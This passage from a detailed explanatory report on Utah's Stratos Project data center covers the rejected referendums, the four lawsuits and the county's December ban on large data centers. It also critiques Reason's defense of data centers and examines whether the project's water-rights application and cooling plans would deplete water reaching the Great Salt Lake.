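O'Leary Digital carried on with the project. "Elections change personnel, they don't change the work in front of us," Palandjian said in KSL's *Data center developers move forward despite voter backlash*. He blamed part of the result on misinformation about the development's size and heat. Brenna Williams did not expect the election to change anything either, and she worried that Smith and Tueller might support the project more than the men they beat. Smith and Tueller both rejected that. Tueller questioned the tax breaks MIDA had granted, and Smith said the state had "kind of bullied" the county. Smith thought the county could not easily stop the project, but could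 be disagreeable enough that the developers might leave.

### The referendum the county stopped

Opponents had first tried to put the commission's decision on the November ballot, filing three referendum applications in early May. County Attorney Stephen Hadfield rejected all three on May 28 after nearly three weeks of review, as Cabrera (2026) reported in *Box Elder County residents won't get to vote on data center referendum*.

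Utah's referendum law lets citizens challenge new laws but not administrative acts, which carry out laws already in force. Hadfield classified both May 4 resolutions as administrative. In his view, the consent resolution only applied the existing MIDA statute, and the agreement with MIDA was a specific contract under a plan MIDA had already adopted. KUER (2026) reported that the county also pointed to the state law that makes its consent irrevocable. Hadfield said he was "legally bound" to reject the applications and expected the sponsors to appeal.

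BEAR did so on June 3. At the end of July, O'Leary Digital and the county asked the court to dismiss the case, making the same argument. According to KSL NewsRadio's *O’Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court* (2026), the county told the court it had "merely agreed" to a request from MIDA and the landowners to include their property in the project area.

Much depends on how free the commissioners were to say no. Officials carrying out a law usually have little choice, and Bingham described the vote that way before the primary, writing that the county "had no legal basis to stand on for a no vote" and would have lost the resulting lawsuits. But the MIDA statute requires a county's consent before MIDA can take in private land, and that requirement would be pointless if a county could not refuse. Deciding whether another body should govern 40,000 acres for 50 years also looks a lot like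 making policy. The county can reasonably answer that the legislature made the policy when it wrote the MIDA statute, and that the commissioners only applied it to one piece of land.

*A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters* (Banta, 2026) explained that the other disputed word is "irrevocable." If the county cannot withdraw its consent, a vote to repeal the resolution might have no effect. BEAR's lawyers also represent the plaintiffs in a second case, where they argue that the legislature may regulate direct democracy but may not "extinguish those pre-existing rights entirely." The November election has passed, so even a win in court would bring a much later vote than the sponsors wanted.

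### The other lawsuits

BEAR's appeal is one of four cases:

| Who sues | Whom | Court and date | Over what | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | Box Elder County and O'Leary Digital | Utah's 1st District Court, June 3 | The rejected referendums | Requests to dismiss; undecided on October 1 |
| Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents | MIDA, Adams, state senator Jerry Stevenson and the county commission | Utah's 3rd District Court, June 3 | The approvals themselves | Undecided on October 1 |
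| Alliance for a Better Utah, Elevate Strategies and their founders | O'Leary and Fox News | Federal court in Utah, July 15 | Defamation | Requests to dismiss; undecided in mid-October |
| Taylor Knuth | O'Leary and Fox News | Federal court in Utah, October 14 | Defamation | Just filed in mid-October |

Only the suit against MIDA could cancel the approvals directly. The plaintiffs want the court to nullify what MIDA and the county did, which would halt the project. David Irvine, one of their lawyers, said in a statement published by Alliance for a Better Utah that MIDA is "an unelected body exercising powers the Utah Constitution never authorized." Irvine called MIDA's control over the land permanent, while county officials put it at 50 years. A ruling for the plaintiffs on that point could also affect MIDA's other project areas, which use the same statute.

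The plaintiffs also make a narrower claim, that MIDA's board did not have enough evidence of the landowners' consent when it voted on April 24, according to KSL's *Second lawsuit takes aim at Box Elder County data center project*. MIDA's draft minutes record signed consent from every owner, so this claim should depend on which documents the board had at the time. Winning on it would help opponents less, because the owners could presumably sign again.

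The defamation suits cannot stop the project. They concern O'Leary's claim, since withdrawn, that several critics were working for the Chinese Communist Party. In September O'Leary's lawyers argued that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken his statements as fact, and both defendants said the statements were protected speech, as Banta (2026) reported in *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*. Courts protect obvious exaggeration, but at least one viewer seems to have believed him, because a Utah senator said "I was duped" and apologized in June for sharing the claim.

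Knuth left his job as executive director of Alliance for a Better Utah on April 2, about two weeks before the project first appeared on a public agenda. He says his part in the controversy was limited to a few social media posts and some private messages. He was looking for work when O'Leary named him on television, and he told the court that his job leads then disappeared, according to KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*. Fox said it had corrected the record on every program where O'Leary made the claims and would fight the suit.

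### Is the project on hold?

"The project is not on hold," Palandjian said on October 1. "Some reporting has suggested it is paused and that is not true." The Salt Lake Tribune had reported in July that O'Leary called the design work "full steam ahead" while MIDA was on "pause." Both accounts can be accurate because the company does the engineering and MIDA has little to review until the company submits a plan.

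Palandjian said the project was "in pre-development," with studies of its environmental and economic effects under way. He gave no timeline for construction. The company filed its revised water application later in October, and environmental groups have since challenged it.

Adams's defeat has not changed the project's legal position, because MIDA's approvals do not depend on who chairs its board. The new commissioners also can't withdraw the county's consent, according to the county's reading of the statute. Opponents' best remaining chances of stopping the project are most likely in the courts and the state permit process. The project could also fail if the developer can't find a tenant or the money.

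### The December ban

On December 2, five days before the moratorium was due to expire, the commissioners unanimously replaced it with a permanent ordinance that bans large data centers in the unincorporated parts of the county. The ordinance still allows a data center in a suitable zone if it needs less than 10 megawatts of generating capacity and uses less than 10 acre-feet of water a year. It must also meet new guidelines and go through county review, according to *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

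The 10-megawatt power limit is a tenth of the usual threshold for a hyperscale data center. Utah's 48 operating data centers average about 19 megawatts each, so one of average size would exceed the limit in rural Box Elder County. The first phase of the Stratos Project alone would use 150 times the limit.

A second ordinance zoned all the previously unzoned land in the county. Perry said most of it is now zoned as "agriculture heritage." A developer who wants to build something else there has to go to the planning commission first, which the Stratos Project never did. Perry said he would have liked such a law years ago, had he known what was coming. He leaves office in January and said he was doing it for future commissioners.

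Neither ordinance affects the Stratos Project because MIDA controls land use there, which is also why the moratorium did not affect it. Another developer with MIDA's backing could avoid the ordinances in the same way if the county commissioners at the time consented, but they would be in a better position to refuse. In May, Perry feared that the developer would build on unzoned land without MIDA and leave the county with nothing. The ban and the new zoning prevent that. They should also cover the 20,050 acres that O'Leary gave up in June, once MIDA formally removes that land from the project area.

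## What exactly does Reason argue?

Christian Britschgi's short opinion piece came out in Reason on May 7, before the land cut, the primaries and the lawsuits. Only a few paragraphs deal with Box Elder County. In the rest, he defends data centers in general, using the Stratos Project to argue that even a huge one causes its neighbors little trouble.

### The steps of the argument

Britschgi doesn't number his points, but they fit together roughly like this:

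1. Data centers impose few externalities. They make little noise or pollution, their small staffs add little traffic, and they use about as much water as an office building.
2. They use enormous amounts of electricity, but there is little evidence that this raises other customers' bills.
3. The Stratos Project shows how small the local effects can be, because it will generate its own power and buy existing water rights.
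4. The entire digital economy depends on data centers.
5. The opposition therefore draws on NIMBY ("not in my backyard") feeling and a general fear of technology, and reasonable arguments won't do much to change either.
6. The building boom will continue, so the backlash will get worse.

The "therefore" in the fifth step is implied. Britschgi writes only that the backlash "draws on" these two feelings, which allows for other motives.

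He is fairly careful about electricity prices, citing the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. It found that data centers had helped raise prices in the mid-Atlantic region and lower them in North Dakota, with little evidence of a nationwide effect by the end of 2024. He is less careful when he says the Stratos Project "will provide data services to the military," because the project has no announced customer.

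### What the cover story adds

Much of the support for the claim that the harms are small comes from Britschgi's (2026) earlier cover story for the magazine's April 2026 issue. *The Joys of Data Centers* relies heavily on Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburban county near Washington with about 200 data centers. In 2000 the county's zoning administrator decided to treat data centers as office buildings, which let developers build them "by-right" in much of the county, meaning without a vote by elected officials. Data centers now pay for about 30 percent of the local budget.

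Britschgi uses Loudoun County as an example of how much Americans can build when the law lets them. But in March 2025 the county's elected board ended by-right approval, so it must now approve each new data center individually, although many pending proposals can go ahead under the old rules. The decision fits Britschgi's view that a backlash follows a boom. It is harder to reconcile with his view that data centers barely affect the people around them, because Loudoun's residents have lived with more data centers than almost anyone else.

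The cover story is also more cautious than the May article in places. In the cover story, Britschgi allowed that some regulation of externalities might be justified. He also quoted a Virginia legislative research report's finding that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, "although a few require substantially more." In May he wrote that their water use is comparable to an office building's, without mentioning the exceptions.

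Large data centers have around 50 permanent workers, according to a McKinsey brief he cites, so they put little strain on roads and schools. Critics also point to these small staffs, arguing that data centers create few lasting jobs for the tax breaks they get.

### What comes from Shawn Regan

Britschgi's claims about the Stratos Project's power and water come from Shawn Regan, a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Regan's *What the Data Center Debate Gets Wrong* (2026) appeared in the institute's magazine, City Journal, the day after the county vote. Citing Regan, Britschgi writes that the developers plan a gas plant on the site and are buying water rights from private owners. The May article concludes that the project "is thus not increasing overall water consumption."

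Regan gave a fuller version of the water argument in Reason's *The Data Center Water Panic Has a Better Answer*. In the western United States, whoever established a water right first has priority in a shortage, and owners can generally sell their rights separately from the land. A data center that needs water has to buy it from someone who already has it. The seller gets paid, and the sale happens only if the buyer values the water more than the seller does. Regan thinks this is a better way to decide how much water a data center should have than rules about cooling equipment or environmental reviews.

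That is a good argument for making data centers buy their water, but it doesn't show that total consumption stays the same. A water right covers more than the water its owner uses up. Diversion is all the water taken from a source, and depletion is the part that never returns. Some of the water a rancher uses for irrigation can seep back into the ground or a stream, while a power plant that evaporates its cooling water returns very little. Moving a right from a ranch to a power plant could therefore increase depletion even if diversion stayed the same. The ranch that first applied to move water to the Stratos Project wanted it used "primarily for power generation" (Thompson, 2026), with a portion for the data center's closed-loop cooling system.

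Regan also concedes a point that weakens Britschgi's general claim. He writes that most data centers get their water from city utilities, often at prices that don't reflect how scarce the water is. Existing users then get no compensation for the extra demand. Regan's account suggests that this externality could be common.

Regan and the Utah protesters also see the review of water transfers differently. He lists hydrological studies and third-party objections among the costs that stop useful trades. These objections often come from people who expect a transfer to leave them with less water. Faster reviews would help buyers and sellers but give the state less time to check whether the objections are right.

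### The case for property rights

Reason is a libertarian magazine, and Britschgi thinks landowners should generally be free to build. He quotes Commissioner Vincent's defense of the landowners and complains that more and more officials elsewhere are abandoning property rights. In the cover story he blames zoning for giving neighbors "an effective veto." He also speaks well of a 1996 federal law that stopped local governments from using zoning to block cellphone towers, though he doesn't explicitly propose a similar law for data centers.

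The ranchers of Hansel Valley are a good example for him. They wanted to sell, and they might have lost the sale if the county had refused. The opponents who drove in from Logan or Salt Lake City would have lost nothing.

But the property argument depends on the harms being small. Owning land doesn't usually entitle anyone to pollute a neighbor's air or take water that belongs to someone else, and libertarians are generally strict about this. If the Stratos Project did either on a large scale, the neighbors could appeal to property rights too.

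The project is also an awkward example of a free market because the developers are relying on MIDA and its tax breaks, which Britschgi doesn't mention. *Utah can welcome data centers*, an opinion piece on the same project from the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights law group, favored letting data centers in but opposed "handouts." A libertarian could support the ranchers' right to sell and oppose MIDA's role without contradiction, and that position seems stronger than Britschgi's unqualified approval.

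Britschgi's evidence that officials elsewhere are abandoning property rights is weak as well. He writes that 20 projects were canceled in the first quarter of 2026 because of "opposition from local officials." His source, Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026), describes them more broadly as canceled "after pushback." A developer who gives up because the neighbors are angry hasn't lost a property right, and Britschgi doesn't say in how many of the 20 cases officials refused permission.

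### From the average data center to this one

Even if the average data center does little harm, one as large as the Stratos Project may do a lot. The tracking company Cleanview (2026) listed 751 operating data centers in the United States in June 2026, with a combined capacity of 31,255 megawatts, or an average of about 42 megawatts each. At 7.5 gigawatts, the Stratos Project would have 180 times the average capacity. It would be about four times as large as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the country's largest operating campus.

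The same tracker listed 1,106 planned data centers averaging about 300 megawatts, roughly seven times the size of those in operation. People's experience with existing data centers is therefore a poor guide to what the next ones will be like, even outside Utah.

The bigger problem is the power plant, because the Stratos Project would burn gas next to the servers. Britschgi's statement that data centers "don't produce much in the way of emissions" is reasonable for a building that gets its electricity from somewhere else. He counts the project's on-site power as evidence of how few neighborhood effects a data center can have, but on-site power only helps with electricity bills. It would make local air quality worse, since the exhaust would come out in Hansel Valley instead of at distant power stations.

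Britschgi doesn't mention that few people live near the site. Noise and fumes that would be intolerable in a suburb might bother hardly anyone there. This point would support his claim about neighbors better than the gas plant does, but it would not address concerns about the Great Salt Lake or about pollution that travels.

Britschgi's argument about economic importance has a similar gap. The digital economy needs data centers, but that doesn't mean it needs this one, or needs it in Hansel Valley. He says people accept that new homes and businesses have to go somewhere but find this harder to accept about data centers. That is a fair complaint about someone who wants none built anywhere, but it doesn't help a county commissioner decide whether a particular valley is a good place for one.

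### Why 770 data centers became 2,788

Britschgi wrote in the cover story that 770 data centers were entering the development pipeline. In May he put the number at 2,788, which he said would increase the country's total by 67 percent. The two figures date from about the same time, so the difference doesn't mean that the pipeline more than tripled in a few months.

The lower count of planned data centers comes from Heatmap News, which counted 770 planned projects in January 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. The higher count comes from a report by the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, and the Technology Councils of North America (TECNA), a trade association. Britschgi called it "a new analysis," but Axios' *America's data center growth hot spots, mapped* had covered it on December 18, 2025. TECNA's *AI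 is Fueling Jobs, Investment, and Growth Across All 50 States* gives 4,149 active data centers and 2,788 more "under construction or announced." The 67 percent figure is the second number divided by the first.

The two sources most likely differ because they count different things. Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026) explains that some directories count every room a company runs inside a building, while Cleanview counts whole buildings and groups them into campuses. In November 2026, Cleanview listed 2,602 planned buildings and 703 planned campuses. Heatmap News counts projects, and one project is often a whole campus, so its figure of 770 is probably closer to a count of campuses. The American Edge Project also includes data centers already under construction.

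The American Edge Project has received much of its money from Meta, Facebook's owner and a major builder of data centers. Meta gave it $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. The group received another $47.5 million in the 2021–22 fiscal year from a source it does not have to disclose. It wants faster permits for data centers and a temporary pause on what it considers excessive state regulation of AI. Britschgi calls it a tech advocacy group but doesn't mention Meta.

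A group like this has an interest in making the boom look big and unstoppable. Its count is still plausible, since Cleanview listed 3,173 buildings as planned or under construction in November 2026. The 67 percent is less reliable because it depends on how many data centers already exist. Cleanview lists only 1,419 operating buildings, so completing the other 3,173 would more than triple the total. Developers will abandon many of these plans, however. Gizmodo reported that Peter Freed, a former director of energy strategy at Meta, expects only about 10 percent of current projects ever to be completed. At that rate, the American Edge Project's figures would imply growth of about 7 percent.

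### What 20 cancellations amount to

Britschgi gives 20 cancellations and 2,788 planned data centers within two paragraphs of each other. Dividing one by the other suggests that opponents stopped about 0.7 percent of the pipeline in a quarter. But the figures come from different trackers, and a canceled campus that Heatmap News counts once could appear several times in the larger count. Its own figures give a better comparison:

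| 20 cancellations compared with | Share |
|---|---|
| 2,788 data centers announced or under construction (American Edge Project) | 0.7% |
| 770 planned projects (Heatmap News, January 2026) | 2.6% |
| 99 planned projects facing local opposition (Heatmap News, January 2026) | 20% |

The middle row is the best estimate for the whole pipeline, though the number of planned projects must have changed during the quarter. At that pace, opponents would stop about a tenth of the January pipeline in a year. The last row is rougher because some of the 20 may not have been among the 99 contested in January, but it fits another Heatmap News finding that about 40 percent of projects facing sustained opposition eventually get canceled. Most developers meet no organized resistance, but cancellation is a serious risk for those who do.

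All these figures are uncertain. Heatmap News called an earlier version of its list of contested projects preliminary and "likely an undercount." Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects in the same quarter, but that total includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones.

Britschgi says the rise in cancellations is a byproduct of the boom. This is partly right, because more proposals give opponents more to fight. But it explains the whole rise only if proposals grew about as fast as cancellations, which went from 6 in 2024 to 25 in 2025. Heatmap News argues that they did not, because data centers' electricity use grew by only about 22 percent. That figure measures data centers already running, not new proposals.

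The trackers don't settle the question either. Construction Dive reported that planned projects in Cleanview's data rose by 203 percent between March and August 2026, while operating projects rose by 124 percent. The country can't have more than doubled its operating data centers in five months, so much of the increase must come from better or different counting. Without a consistent count of proposals over several years, nobody can say how much of the rise comes from stronger opposition.

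### From small harms to irrational opponents

Even if Britschgi is right that data centers do little harm, that wouldn't show that their opponents are acting on NIMBY feeling or fear of technology. Some may be wrong about the water or the noise, and good evidence could change their minds. Others may object to how officials made the decision, as many people did in Tremonton.

His best evidence about motives is that big-box stores and hog farms are ugly too, yet there is no nationwide revolt against them. This suggests that something besides looks is driving the opposition to data centers. But developers are trying to increase the number of data centers by two thirds, and the comparison would be fairer if they were also trying to add hog farms at that rate.

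Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who wants a national moratorium, doesn't fit either motive well. He worries that AI will eliminate jobs and increase inequality, which Britschgi restates in parentheses as "improve productivity" and "produce wealth," as if Sanders were describing the same things in negative terms. But automation can raise total output while leaving many people worse off, and someone who expects both can oppose it without misunderstanding the technology.

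The cover story also makes Britschgi's pessimism about persuasion hard to accept. In it, he cited a December 2025 Navigator Research poll in which 58 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about new data center construction, and most had no clear view on whether data centers were good or bad. He concluded that voters "aren't too agitated" either way. By May he was writing that hatred of data centers was "only growing." Both could be true if a committed minority was getting angrier, or if opinion had changed since December. But people without a clear view are the most open to argument. Britschgi presumably agreed, since his cover story was meant, according to its subtitle, to debunk the backlash.

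### Which claims can be tested

Most of the argument is about facts. Researchers can measure noise and emissions, compare electricity bills in places with and without new data centers, and check how much water a transfer uses up. They can also measure the economic benefits, although the future gains from AI are mostly guesswork for now. Motives are harder to measure, but researchers can survey opponents about what worries them and whether new information changes their views.

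Other parts are value judgments, so two people could agree on every measurement in Hansel Valley and still disagree about whether the county should have consented. They might disagree about whether a rancher's freedom to sell matters more than the wishes of people nearby, or about how much local damage a national benefit can justify, especially when the people harmed are not the ones who benefit. When Britschgi calls the externalities "limited" and the economic importance "extreme," he is both estimating their size and judging how much they matter.

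Britschgi's prediction that the backlash will get worse is testable, but he gives no number or date. "Worse" could mean more cancellations, a larger share of projects canceled, or more hostile poll results, and one of these could rise while another falls. The prediction also doesn't depend on the rest of his argument, since someone who thinks data centers are very harmful would make the same prediction for the opposite reason. McLaren (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations double* that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. This supports Britschgi's prediction but not his claim that the harms are small.

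## Would the project take water from the Great Salt Lake?

The developers want to take water from a spring-fed stream that drains toward the lake, not from the lake itself. A ranch in Hansel Valley has used the stream for irrigation for decades, so the lake would lose water only if the data center and its power plant used up more than the ranch does now. Reason treats it as settled that they won't, because the developers are buying existing water rights. That may turn out to be true, but the purchase doesn't prove it, and the state has not yet checked the developers' figures.

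### The state of the lake

The Great Salt Lake has no outlet, so it loses water only by evaporation, according to the Ballard Center's *The Current State of Great Salt Lake*. Its level depends on how much water reaches it, and farms, cities and industry have been taking water from its tributaries since the 1800s. In November 2022 the lake fell to a record low. *Protest of Change Application a54385*, by Scott Lake of the Center for Biological Diversity, says that the water became saltier, large numbers of the brine shrimp and brine flies that birds eat died, and more dust blew off the exposed lakebed (Lake, 2026).

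The Great Salt Lake could fall to another record low in 2026, according to KVNU's *Utahns will have more chances to weigh in*. In July, a woman who had splashed at a beach on the lake's northern tip as a child took reporters there and found only dry mud (Knox 2026, *Critics call for more details about Stratos data center*).

Researchers estimate that the lake needs about a million more acre-feet of water a year to start refilling. The Stratos Project's engineers estimate that it would use up about 987 acre-feet a year at full size, or about 0.1 percent of that amount. A project of this size won't decide what happens to the lake on its own, but many small uses add up. In 2022, Governor Cox cited growing demand when he suspended new rights to most of the basin's surface water and groundwater, so the developers have to take over rights that someone else already holds.

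### What a Utah water right covers

A water right lets its owner take up to a set amount of water from a particular source and use it for a particular purpose in a particular place. To change the place or purpose, the owner files a change application with the state's Division of Water Rights. The state engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, decides whether to approve it.

According to the engineering report in the developers' October application, the campus would divert about 1,215 acre-feet of water a year and return about 229 as treated wastewater and irrigation runoff. What matters for the lake is the depletion, the roughly 987 acre-feet a year that wouldn't be returned.

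Under the Utah Legislature's *Water Rights Amendments* (2026), usually called H.B. 60, the state engineer must approve an application if there is reason to believe that:

- the new use will not impair anyone else's water right
- the plan is physically and economically feasible
- it would not harm the public welfare
- the applicant can afford to complete the works
- the applicant filed in good faith and not to speculate.

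Wilhelmsen may also attach conditions to keep the new use from depleting more water than the old one. But the law compares the new use with the currently approved use, which may exceed the owner's actual use. As a partial safeguard, if part of a right has gone unused for seven years in a row, the law presumes that moving that part would leave less water for other users, unless the applicant rebuts this. Wilhelmsen can consider this issue only if a protester names a right of their own that would suffer, or if she notifies the applicant within 90 days of the filing. For the October application, the notice deadline is January 13, 2027.

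Until H.B. 60 took effect on May 6, two days after the county vote, Wilhelmsen could reject an application that would interfere with a more beneficial use of the water. Opponents had argued that restoring the lake was such a use. The law also removed broad harm to the public welfare as a ground for rejection, according to Axios' *New Utah law limits opposition to massive data center proposal* (2026), but it kept a narrower test limited mostly to effects on the water itself. Wilhelmsen said in December that the lake can still be a factor, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026).

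Environmental groups disagree about how much Utah's new water rights law hurts them. Zachary Frankel of the Utah Rivers Council said Utah had given up a tool for keeping water in the lake (Daily Herald, *New water rights law gives less weight to pushback citing broad impact*). Rob Dubuc of Friends of Great Salt Lake said his group usually relies on parts of the law that are still intact. By contrast, Idaho's new law treats data centers' water use as conflicting with the public interest, according to Anderson and Stellato's University of Colorado law school report, *Thirst for Data*.

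### Three applications in seven months

In March, Bar H Ranch asked to move 1,900 acre-feet of water a year from Salt Wells Spring Stream to the project. News From The States reported that about 3,900 people filed protests at $15 each, paying the state about $58,500 in total. The ranch withdrew the application on May 6, according to the Utah Governor's Office, or May 7, according to KSL's *New Utah law raises concerns*. The withdrawal voided the protests, and the state did not refund the fees. Anyone who wanted to object to the next application would have to pay again and argue under the new law.

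A second application, filed on April 28, covered only 11 acre-feet, enough for the basic needs of about 20 households. KVNU noted that it included no details about how the gas plant would use water or what type of plant it would be. The developers also withdrew this application in May.

Reason's timing was unlucky because it published its claim about the project's water on May 7, just as the main application disappeared. According to Lake, that application covered how much water the ranch had historically diverted but not how much it had consumed.

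O'Leary's company filed the third application on October 15. It is much more detailed and includes a hydrology study. It covers the ranch's right to divert up to 1,712 acre-feet a year. The project's planned diversion is about 30 percent lower, though some opponents have described the full 1,712 acre-feet as the amount the project would take.

By the December 1 deadline, people and organizations had filed more than 900 protests, some with many signers. That was less than a quarter of the spring total. The new law or the second $15 fee may have discouraged people, or they may have thought their objections were already on record.

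The developers' earlier figures help explain why opponents distrust the new one. According to Lake's protest, the company's representatives said in April that the development would use only 24 acre-feet. The October estimate is 41 times as high. FOX 13's *More than 2,300 protest filings challenge water application* reported that representatives were also trying to secure rights to 13,000 acre-feet in the area. Friends of Great Salt Lake's *File a protest against the Box Elder data center water rights application* (2026) traces that total to a technical representative who spoke of needing 3,000 acre-feet on the site and 10,000 near Snowville, a town to the north. These numbers may describe different things, such as server cooling alone and the most water the developers might ever want. If the developers still intend to acquire the rest, the October application covers only a small part of the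 project's water.

### Would the campus use up less than the ranch does?

The developers say it would not. Their application projects lower diversion and depletion than "under the current use," according to Banta's *Kevin O’Leary again claims his data center project will send more water* (2026). Palandjian, the chief executive of O'Leary Digital, argues that very little of the ranch's irrigation water now leaves the property. The company would send the water it doesn't consume through a 2.5-mile pipeline toward the lake. "We have capped our use below what the land consumes today," he said in KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*.

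The claim depends on how much water the ranch actually consumes. The project would deplete 987 acre-feet a year, about 58 percent of what the ranch may legally divert. If the ranch takes its full 1,712 acre-feet and the fields and plants use up most of it, the project would leave more water than before. If the ranch takes only 1,000 acre-feet and uses up 80 percent, the project would increase depletion by 187 acre-feet a year.

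The ranch's water use is somewhat uncertain. Lake wrote in May that the state's satellite images showed no sign of irrigation in the area tied to the water right in the first application. The October application involves a right with a different number, so his observation may not apply to it. Meters, crop records and field inspections could provide better evidence of the ranch's use than either side's legal arguments.

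Five environmental groups filed a joint protest on December 1: Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, the Center for Biological Diversity, the American Bird Conservancy, the Sierra Club and the Utah Rivers Council. Their lawyers at Earthjustice wrote that the water is "hydrologically connected" to the lake and nearby wetlands. They also objected to turning a seasonal irrigation right into a year-round industrial supply. This second objection is a good one, because little water evaporates in winter, so water that a rancher leaves in the stream then can flow on toward the lake.

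They are right about the connection. Hood (1971), in *Hydrologic Reconnaissance of Hansel Valley and Northern Rozel Flat, Box Elder County*, described the valley as "directly tributary to Great Salt Lake." Hood, a hydrologist with the U.S. Geological Survey, estimated that 11,000 acre-feet of groundwater left the valley's aquifers each year:

| Where the groundwater went | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
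| Into the air, by evaporation and through plants | 7,600 |
| Into streams from springs, without being used up | 2,400 |
| Out of the valley underground | 1,000 |

These estimates are rough, since the fieldwork took only seven person-days in 1969, but they give some support to each side. Spring water does flow toward the lake, and the project's 987 acre-feet is about two fifths of the unconsumed spring flow. But most of the valley's groundwater never reaches the lake. People in the valley were also spreading salty spring water on saltgrass meadows, where much of it would have evaporated. Palandjian's statement that irrigation water is "lost on the flat" is therefore believable.

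The pipeline could help the lake, but only slightly. It would end near the downstream edge of the ranch, and according to the application, it is unclear how much of the water would reach the lake. If the stream supplied the full 1,712 acre-feet, the developers could send at most about 725 acre-feet through the pipeline. Even if none of that water reaches the lake today and all of it would in future, the lake would gain less than a tenth of 1 percent of what it needs to recover. The pipeline could also carry water past wetlands that now benefit from the ranch's runoff.

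Two other protests came from organizations that don't generally oppose development. The Bear River Canal Company, a major holder of water rights, argued that any increase in depletion would hurt the lake and senior water users. That is true, but it doesn't show that depletion would increase. Riley Peck, who directs Utah's Division of Wildlife Resources, wrote that the application "appears to show an enlargement of the water right," which could harm his agency's water rights and wildlife. His objection is harder to dismiss as activism because he works for the state government, which has promoted the project.

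Friends of Great Salt Lake worries most about Locomotive Springs, the state waterfowl area near the site, which it says has lost 80 percent of its flow. The group blames groundwater pumping for the loss, while the October application involves a surface stream. The stream and the groundwater may be linked, and the group complains that the developers have not studied whether they are.

### Cooling the servers

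Many older data centers cool themselves by evaporation. Fans blow warm air over wet pads, and the evaporating water carries the heat away. This uses little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the water.

In a closed-loop system, the same liquid circulates repeatedly, carrying heat away from the chips, so the loop uses almost no water after it is first filled. But some closed-loop systems release that heat through a cooling tower, which evaporates water. Dry cooling avoids this by blowing air across a radiator, as a car does. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, notes that Microsoft has introduced data center designs that use no water for cooling.

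The Stratos campus would divert more than a million gallons of water a day on average, according to the October figures. The Governor's Office describes the project as a closed loop with dry cooling and "no continuous water draw," which may be accurate for the servers but is wrong for the campus as a whole.

### Cooling the power plant

The power plant's water needs depend on its type. A combined-cycle plant has to condense the steam from its second turbine, and a plant with cooling towers does this by evaporating additional water. Reciprocating engines have no steam to condense and can release their heat through radiators, so they can run on very little water.

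Air can also condense the steam. ITIF found that dry cooling cuts a power plant's water consumption by more than 90 percent, but the fans use 1 to 1.5 percent of the plant's output, compared with about 0.5 percent for a cooling tower. For a 7.5-gigawatt plant, the fans would need 75 to 113 megawatts. Dry cooling works poorly above about 80°F, and Hansel Valley gets much hotter than that in summer. Some plants therefore use a hybrid system, with air on mild days and evaporation on hot ones, which saves up to 75 percent of the water.

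### Is five gallons per megawatt-hour possible?

Using up 987 acre-feet a year works out to about 322 million gallons, or a little under 900,000 gallons a day. If the project ran 7.5 gigawatts of generators all year, it would produce 65.7 million megawatt-hours. Dividing one by the other gives about 5 gallons of water per megawatt-hour. That is very low:

| Type of plant | Gallons used up per megawatt-hour | Acre-feet a year at 7.5 gigawatts |
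|---|---|---|
| Average U.S. plant that runs on heat, excluding hydropower | 470 | 94,800 |
| Typical combined-cycle gas plant | 200 | 40,300 |
| The same with hybrid cooling | 50 or more | 10,100 or more |
| The same with dry cooling | under 20 | under 4,000 |
| Stratos, whole campus, October application | 5 | 987 |

The 470 figure comes from ITIF, and the 200 figure comes from Thompson (2026) in *Data Center Watch*, a column on western land and energy. The hybrid and dry rows apply ITIF's percentage savings to Thompson's figure.

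Thompson estimated that a 9-gigawatt combined-cycle plant running at 60 percent of capacity would use about 9.5 billion gallons of water a year. That is about 29,000 acre-feet, more than twice the 13,000 acre-feet the developers had talked about acquiring, though Thompson thought the two amounts were in line. His estimate assumes ordinary wet cooling, which the developers say they won't use.

Ben Abbott, an ecologist at Brigham Young University who directs the nonprofit Grow the Flow, doesn't believe the October figure either. In *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*, he said that to meet that figure, even with reciprocating engines, the project would have to use 10 to 100 times less water for its power than the best plants today. He said "there is not an example anywhere on the planet" of a combined-cycle plant that uses so little.

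This seems too strong. A range of 10 to 100 times the project's rate is 50 to 500 gallons per megawatt-hour, which fits plants that cool partly or wholly by evaporation, not the plants that use the least water. A fully dry-cooled plant condenses its steam without evaporating water, so it needs water mostly for topping up the boilers and cleaning. It could plausibly use only 5 gallons per megawatt-hour, and so could engines cooled by radiators.

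Abbott has a stronger complaint, that the developers "don't tell us how they're going to achieve" this. Banta reports that their application names two different types of gas plant but otherwise leaves open how they will generate the power. The engineering report describes a closed loop that recovers 90 percent of its water and adds 10 percent fresh. But a loop can't recover water that has evaporated, so the 90 percent doesn't show how much water the plant needs, which depends on the equipment and how it sheds heat.

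The 5 gallons also has to cover everything else on the campus, including server cooling, restrooms for 4,850 employees and 154 acres of landscaping. Thompson estimates that irrigating 500 acres of Utah alfalfa takes 1,900 acre-feet of water. At that rate, the landscaping would take 585 acre-feet, nearly half of what the campus plans to divert, though desert plants would need far less.

According to Deseret News, Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, used 35.1 million gallons of water on site and 1.1 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 32 gallons per megawatt-hour. At that rate, Stratos would need about 6,400 acre-feet a year before its power plant used any. To stay within 987 acre-feet, the developers would have to cool both the servers and the generators almost entirely with air.

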